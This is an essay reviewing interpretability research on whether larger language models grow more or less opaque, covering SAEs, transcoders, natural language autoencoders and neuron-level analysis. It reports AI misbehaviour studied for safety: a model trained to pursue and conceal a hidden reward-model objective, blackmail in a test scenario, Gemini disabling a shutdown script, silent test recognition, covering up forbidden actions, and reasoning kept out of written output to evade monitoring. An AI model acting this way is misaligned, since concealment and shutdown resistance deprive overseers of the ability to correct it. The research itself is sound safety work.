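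Other features mainly direct attention. Removing the ones identified from the weights changed the attention pattern at least nine times as much as removing comparison features, and often far more. Such a feature may not correspond to any recognizable word. In the Gemma models, features that promote a clear set of words tended to interact less with the next layer's attention than other features. A list of easily named output words would therefore leave out much of the mechanism that moves information between tokens, although some of the omitted features may have clear meanings in context.

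On average across layers, 24.0% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B met the "semantic" criteria. This difference isn't evidence that larger models have more readable features, because Liu and Deng set the cutoffs separately for each model, at the median of a layer two-thirds of the way through it, which makes the two figures more similar. Features for different spellings of one word also do well on the test, though they are close to the opposite of abstract.

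In preliminary notes from May 2026, researchers at Anthropic looked at the later features that a feature feeds into. Raw weights are a poor guide because almost any two features have some weight between them, even if they never fire together. The researchers therefore multiply the weight $V_{ij}$ by a measure of how often the two are active at once:

$$\text{connection} = V_{ij}\times\frac{\text{average of } s_is_j}{\text{average of } s_j}$$

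In one example, two features both fire on the word "green" and promote similar words. When the researchers asked the model for the color of grass, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the first did nothing. This is because the second feature leads to features for naming colors, while the first leads mostly to features for color codes. Suppressing the first did change the answer when the question was about the code for green.

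The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, only one feature would change the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, rank the features in each group. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.457 using only the texts that activate each feature. Adding the words each feature promotes barely helped (0.446), but also adding the connections improved the score to 0.355. The result is rough because there were only ten groups, and the groups were hard by design. Even so, the usual information led to strikingly little improvement over guessing.

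The same approach helped with a question like the one about deception features. Several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to represent desperation, but only one connected to features for acting on desperation rather than talking about it. Of these features, only that one made the model resort to blackmail in a test scenario when strengthened.

### Does computation become easier to read in larger models?

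The best study across model sizes is *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which built graphs to study planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to represent "accountant" before it writes the article.

The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Its graphs contain features for "accountant" that activate features for saying "an", and removing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had the same kind of features, but often too few of them were active. Raising the features to five times their usual strength where a model had failed made "an" much more likely.

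So a mechanism that researchers can find and test becomes stronger with size, but this doesn't mean the computation becomes easier to read. The smallest models lack the mechanism, so there is less to explain in them. Even in the largest model, the planning features accounted for only a small part of the total influence on the answer, probably because much of the graph concerns the need for an article of either kind. On a harder task, completing rhyming couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found that even the larger models did not write a line so that it led up to its rhyme.

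Haiku plans the last word of a line in some poems. For example, it activates features for "rabbit" before it starts the line that will end in that word, and those features influence the words leading up to it. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either Haiku did not plan or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word, and we can't tell which from the graphs.

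Ameisen and colleagues compared the largest transcoders they trained for Haiku and for the 18-layer model:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The researchers describe Haiku's features as richer in many cases. Yet Haiku's transcoder left nearly twice as much unexplained as the smaller model's, despite having three times as many features and more of them active. A still larger transcoder would reduce the gap, as with ordinary SAEs, so this doesn't prove that Haiku is harder to read in principle. But with the tools the researchers had, Haiku's more abstract vocabulary covered its computation less well.

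There is one hint, however, that a larger model's computation may be easier to read. For two-digit addition, both Haiku and the smaller model combine a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit, but Ameisen and colleagues presented Haiku's graph because its patterns were clearer. A model that is good at a task may have a cleaner way of doing it. The difference in clarity was an impression from one task, though, and the smaller model was much worse at addition unless the prompt began with "calc:".

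A direct test would use the transcoders for the five Qwen3 models on prompts that all five answer correctly. For each model, researchers could record how many nodes it takes to account for a fixed share of the output, how much influence comes from error nodes, and how accurately the graph predicts the effect of removing a feature. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

### Fewer mechanisms or more roles?

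There is a good argument that abstract features should make the computation simpler. With 100 adjectives, two operations (opposites and synonyms) and three languages, a researcher would have 600 combinations to trace if each language had its own machinery. If the languages share the step that selects a meaning, there are 200, plus the step that puts the meaning into words. The swaps in Haiku suggest that its languages share the selection step, at least in part. Harrasse and colleagues likewise report that their small multilingual models use consistent circuits for equivalent questions in different languages.

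An even better example is a Haiku feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in tables of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement would end, and in academic citations. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which the model can get by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Someone who understands the feature in plain arithmetic therefore already understands part of how the model completes citations.

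But the shared feature explains only part of the computation. The researchers still don't know how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition, or how it selects the numbers to add. When a feature is reused, some of the difficulty shifts from explaining the feature to explaining what determines when and how the model uses it.

A shared feature can also have opposite effects in different places. Given the code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, Haiku correctly continues with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push the model toward outputting "9", as they would in a simple sum, but they also feed the multiplication that leads to 27. Other features, which recognize the type of expression, favor the multiplication. A label such as "adds 4 and 5" is accurate in both cases but doesn't predict which number the model will output.

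Which effect is larger depends on how the model selects between roles. If a few general features, such as those for the type of expression, determine the role across many tasks, a researcher could learn them once and apply that knowledge across those tasks. If each task has its own way of selecting roles, a smaller set of abstract features would mean more exceptions to learn. Lindsey and colleagues think the multiplication example may reflect a general strategy, but they base this on a single graph.

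## Do more abstract features make larger models less opaque?

The hope that language models become easier to understand as they grow rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Larger models have more abstract features.
2. Abstract features match human concepts better than features for particular words do.
3. People can therefore read more of a larger model's internal state.
4. They can then better verify what the model aims at.

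Comparisons within the Gemma 3 family offer some support for the claim about larger models. But much of the gain is in Serbian, which the smallest models handle badly. The comparisons also stop at 27 billion parameters, and some current models are dozens of times larger.

Even an abstract feature may not match a human concept. It could represent something people have no word for, such as a property of arguments that helps a model predict how they continue. Automatic labeling would then give the feature the nearest familiar name. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare this kind of danger to a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to predict human emotions. The standard analysis had failed to correct for its many statistical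 comparisons. Méloux and colleagues point out that SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

To read more of a model's internal state, researchers need named features that cover a larger share of what the model represents. A larger model probably represents more things, so a longer list of readable features may not increase that share. In the GPT-4 and Qwen3 comparisons, a dictionary of fixed size missed more of the variation in the larger models.

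Verifying an aim is the most demanding step. An aim shows in how a model chooses between actions across many situations, so a person has to know which concepts guide those choices. An active deception feature might reflect only the topic or a character in a story. And to conclude that a model has no hidden aim, an auditor has to know that the search would have found one. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden aim, and that an audit finds it 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a hidden aim is

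$$\frac{0.1\times0.4}{0.1\times0.4+0.9}\approx 4\%$$

This is a useful reduction from 10%, but it depends on knowing the 60% rate, which researchers can measure only for aims they have planted themselves.

### A model with a secret objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted such an aim in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal why. It added chocolate to recipes because its hidden objective was to do whatever it expected reward models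 to score highly.

Other researchers, who did not know the objective, then tried to find it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, praises the experiment but doubts that its methods would work on a real hidden aim. The auditors had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate search of the training data.

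*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that supports this doubt, with AI agents as the auditors. The agents succeeded when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the model, and failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have worked partly as an index to those documents. If a model had a real hidden aim, there might be no such documents to find, for example because the model had pieced the aim together from many harmless-looking texts.

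### SAE features against linear probes

Auditors who already know what to look for can collect examples and train a linear probe. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team compared this with using SAE features to detect harmful intent. A probe works on the whole activation $\mathbf{x}$, while a sparse SAE classifier uses the strengths of only a few features:

$$\text{probe score}=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b \qquad\quad \text{SAE score}=v_1s_1+\dots+v_ks_k+b'$$

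The weights $\mathbf{w}$ and $v_1$ to $v_k$, and the constants $b$ and $b'$, come from training on labeled examples. The Google DeepMind team expected the SAE classifier to work better on kinds of text it had not seen in training, since a few interpretable features should be more robust than an arbitrary direction, but reports that this prediction was largely false. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning (removing chosen knowledge from a model). The post cites a counterexample from Nguyen and colleagues, in which SAE features seemed better for detecting personal information, though they did worse on English-only text.

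The team's prediction follows from the hopeful argument. If features track meaning regardless of wording, a classifier built on them should be the one that still works when the wording changes.

Two faults of SAEs may explain why it didn't. The activation is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction and its error, so the probe's score contains a term that the features don't capture:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r})$$

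If part of the evidence for harmful intent lies in the SAE's reconstruction error, only the probe can use it. Absorption could also leave a "harmful intent" feature inactive on some kinds of harm. In either case, the model may still have an abstract representation of harmful intent, which the probe may read more completely than the SAE does.

The team concluded that SAEs are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, while a purpose-built dataset is better for studying a known target. But a hidden objective is something nobody knows to look for, and SAEs also had trouble finding one when their training data contained no mention of it.

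### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the SAE's list of features with a written description. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the activation reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

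$$\text{loss}=\text{average of }\|\mathbf{x}-R(V(\mathbf{x}))\|^2$$

Here $V(\mathbf{x})$ is the verbalizer's text, and $R$ turns that text back into an activation. The verbalizer learns by trial and error and gets a higher reward when its description leads to a better reconstruction.

This loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To start them off in plain English, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on another model's summaries of what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries. The NLA typically captured 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations after this stage, and this rose to 60% to 80% after the main training. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered these figures only slightly, so a private code probably plays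 little part.

The researchers then gave AI agents the model with the secret objective. This time, neither the NLA nor the SAE was trained on the invented documents. Agents with the NLA could identify the objective without access to the model's training data, and the NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of that data. The SAE did not reliably help in either case. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes, which was one of the symptoms, but none for reward-model bias, the more abstract idea that connected them.

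The NLA had an advantage, however. It started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the invented documents. The researchers think NLA training drew out this knowledge, which would also be possible in a real audit. The result also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models in general. The NLA did not help agents that could search only the pretraining data, because a search for "reward model" found the invented study almost immediately.

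NLAs have also helped with problems that researchers did not plant deliberately. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

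They used the same method to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized a test without saying so in its output. For each response, they described the activations at 50 random tokens and counted the response if any description clearly referred to a test. By this measure, the model showed awareness in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, its written output never mentioned a test. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate, as expected if the method detects something real. But on a blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, so the percentages are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model recognizes one.

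The main weakness is that the descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The descriptions got broad themes right more often than details, and true claims tended to recur across neighboring tokens. But this kind of check works only for claims about the text, not for claims about what the model was thinking. The verbalizer is a language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. An SAE feature is computed with a simple formula, which is much less able to add information that isn't in the activation.

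Steering provides some evidence that the descriptions reflect what the model uses. In one experiment, the system prompt set a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random direction of the same strength. But the effect is fragile because the original behavior depends on small details of the setup.

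The NLAs for three Claude models may also show an effect of scale. The Opus 4.6 NLA, presumably for the largest of the three models, reconstructed activations less well than the two Haiku NLAs, but it did best on four of five tests of how informative the descriptions were. It might therefore be harder to describe a larger model's state completely but easier to learn something useful from it. The NLAs had different amounts of training, and the researchers warn against treating this as a controlled comparison.

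### Why two AI companies changed direction

Google DeepMind's team no longer treats fully reverse-engineering neural networks as its main goal. One reason is that SAEs still leave a significant error, which shows no sign of going away. Another is self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when researchers remove one, which makes the experiment misleading about what that part did. Models also increasingly work as agents over many steps, which makes the computation behind an action much longer.

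The team now tests its methods on "proxy tasks", such as finding a planted goal, and tries the simplest method first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was meant to shut it down, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. The researchers simply read the model's written reasoning and found that two conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

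Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had explained this change of outlook in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. The episode's summary suggests that reading 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help greatly if combined with other techniques. Nanda also saw no realistic prospect of interpretability providing the robust guarantees that some people want from it.

Given those figures, repeated checks would make random misses rare. If a readable concept appears in 90% of checks, three independent checks would all miss it only one time in a thousand. But no number of checks would catch one of the 10% of concepts that the tools can't read at all, for example because it is missing from the dictionary.

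The best reply to DeepMind's position is a comment on the post by the researcher Richard Ngo. He argues that important discoveries seldom begin with a plan for how they will be useful, and he prefers scientific approaches that show in advance whether a method works. Proxy tasks can't easily show this, because success at finding planted goals may not carry over to real ones. Google DeepMind acknowledges the problem, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, so it does well on a benchmark but misses strategic deception. The team proposes to keep checking whether the tasks still resemble the real goal. It also regards reverse-engineering as one bet among several and doesn't want everyone to stop working on it.

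Anthropic made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that its interpretability team now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating activations into text has worked better, and Anthropic now uses monitors based on it in production. The company also needs to explain real incidents, including cases where its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

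*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply to DeepMind's post, argues that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an NLA's description, and that the verbalizer may invent the thoughts that people are watching for. A company that relied on such monitors would be using one model it doesn't understand to explain another. This objection also applies to Anthropic's plan, and it is serious when NLAs are used as proof of a model's aims. It matters less when investigators treat a description as a lead and check it by other means, as they did with the Russian answers. Anthropic doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be its main defense.

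### Are the neurons already readable?

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues in the 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers gave up on studying a network's own parts too early. Cammarata thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to do several unrelated things. If that is right, researchers could study neurons directly and would not need SAEs to untangle them.

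Early interpretability researchers found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model. Cammarata added architectural improvements that have since become common, without changing the model's size or training data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly readable. A small version might have a single neuron for cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

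Unlike in the hopeful argument, the larger image models have more specific units rather than more abstract ones, and units are about equally readable at every model size.

For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each direction is a pole. The results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier language model.

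When one follows a neuron through training, many of the seemingly unrelated inputs it responds to turn out to be related. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. It could explain how a neuron goes from responding to a spelling to responding to a meaning while keeping traces of both.

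The figures are preliminary, and they depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job. The essay doesn't treat the percentage as precise. A comparison with random networks would help in interpreting it, as it would for SAE features.

The harder problem is that knowing what each neuron does may not reveal what the network does with them together. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) cites related work which found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once, which supports Cammarata. But the same related work found that models spread individual facts over many neurons, so a person would have to read a whole group to recover one fact.

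In their own tests on open models, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. This resembles DeepMind's result for SAE features. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. Using neurons also requires no dictionary, which removes one source of error from comparisons between models of different sizes.

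Neurons and SAE features may also represent different things. Most of the features that Templeton and colleagues sampled from Claude 3 Sonnet had no closely matching neuron in the preceding layers. Finding readable neurons therefore wouldn't prove that the SAE features are artifacts.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

Studying models' internals has become more important because their written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute warns more generally in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops.

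The Gemini shutdown case shows what people would lose if they could no longer read a model's reasoning. The researchers read it with little effort and no special tools, and found a possible explanation that they could test with a single change to the prompt.

Better tools for internals might not make up for this loss. Let $c$ be the share of a model's relevant reasoning that appears in its written output, and $i$ the share of the rest that people can read from its activations. The share they can see is then

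$$c+(1-c)\,i$$

A larger model could be harder to oversee even if its features are more readable. Suppose an older model writes down 80% of its reasoning and tools recover 20% of the rest, so people can see 84% in total. If a newer model writes down only 50% and tools recover 60% of the rest, people can see 80%, even though the tools are three times as effective. The tools would have to recover 68% to match the older model's total. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either share for a real model.

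The trend depends on training as well as size. Newer models are trained differently, and a company could train a large model to write out more of its reasoning. But a capable model can do more reasoning without writing it out, so the problem probably grows with the abilities companies seek by building larger models.

### Opacity of a feature, a behavior and a whole model

Whether larger models are more or less opaque can depend on what people are trying to understand. To understand a single feature, they need to know what it responds to and what it does. This may be slightly easier in larger models, since some of their features carry over more reliably to another language. But Cammarata's image models were about equally readable at every size, and an abstract feature can have more roles to explain.

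To explain a single behavior, people need to know what caused it. Scale could make the causes easier to find if a larger model uses a cleaner or more general mechanism, as the larger Qwen3 models did when they chose "an" before "accountant". It could also make them harder to find by letting models act for hours. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical in sessions longer than about ten thousand tokens. Investigators have to choose which parts of a long session to examine, and they may miss the moment when the model made its decision.

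To understand a whole model, people need to know that nothing important remains unexplained. A Google DeepMind team suspects that networks have some readable structure and a long tail of increasingly messy rules that also affect performance. The team thinks most successes have come from the readable structure, with little progress on the messy rules. A larger model could have more of both.

Suppose people can explain 80 of the 100 important behaviors of a small model and 900 of the 1,000 important behaviors of a large one. An important behavior of the large model is more likely to have an explanation, but 100 remain unexplained instead of 20. That may be acceptable for someone who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer, but someone who has to rule out a hidden aim needs to know what the other 100 behaviors are.
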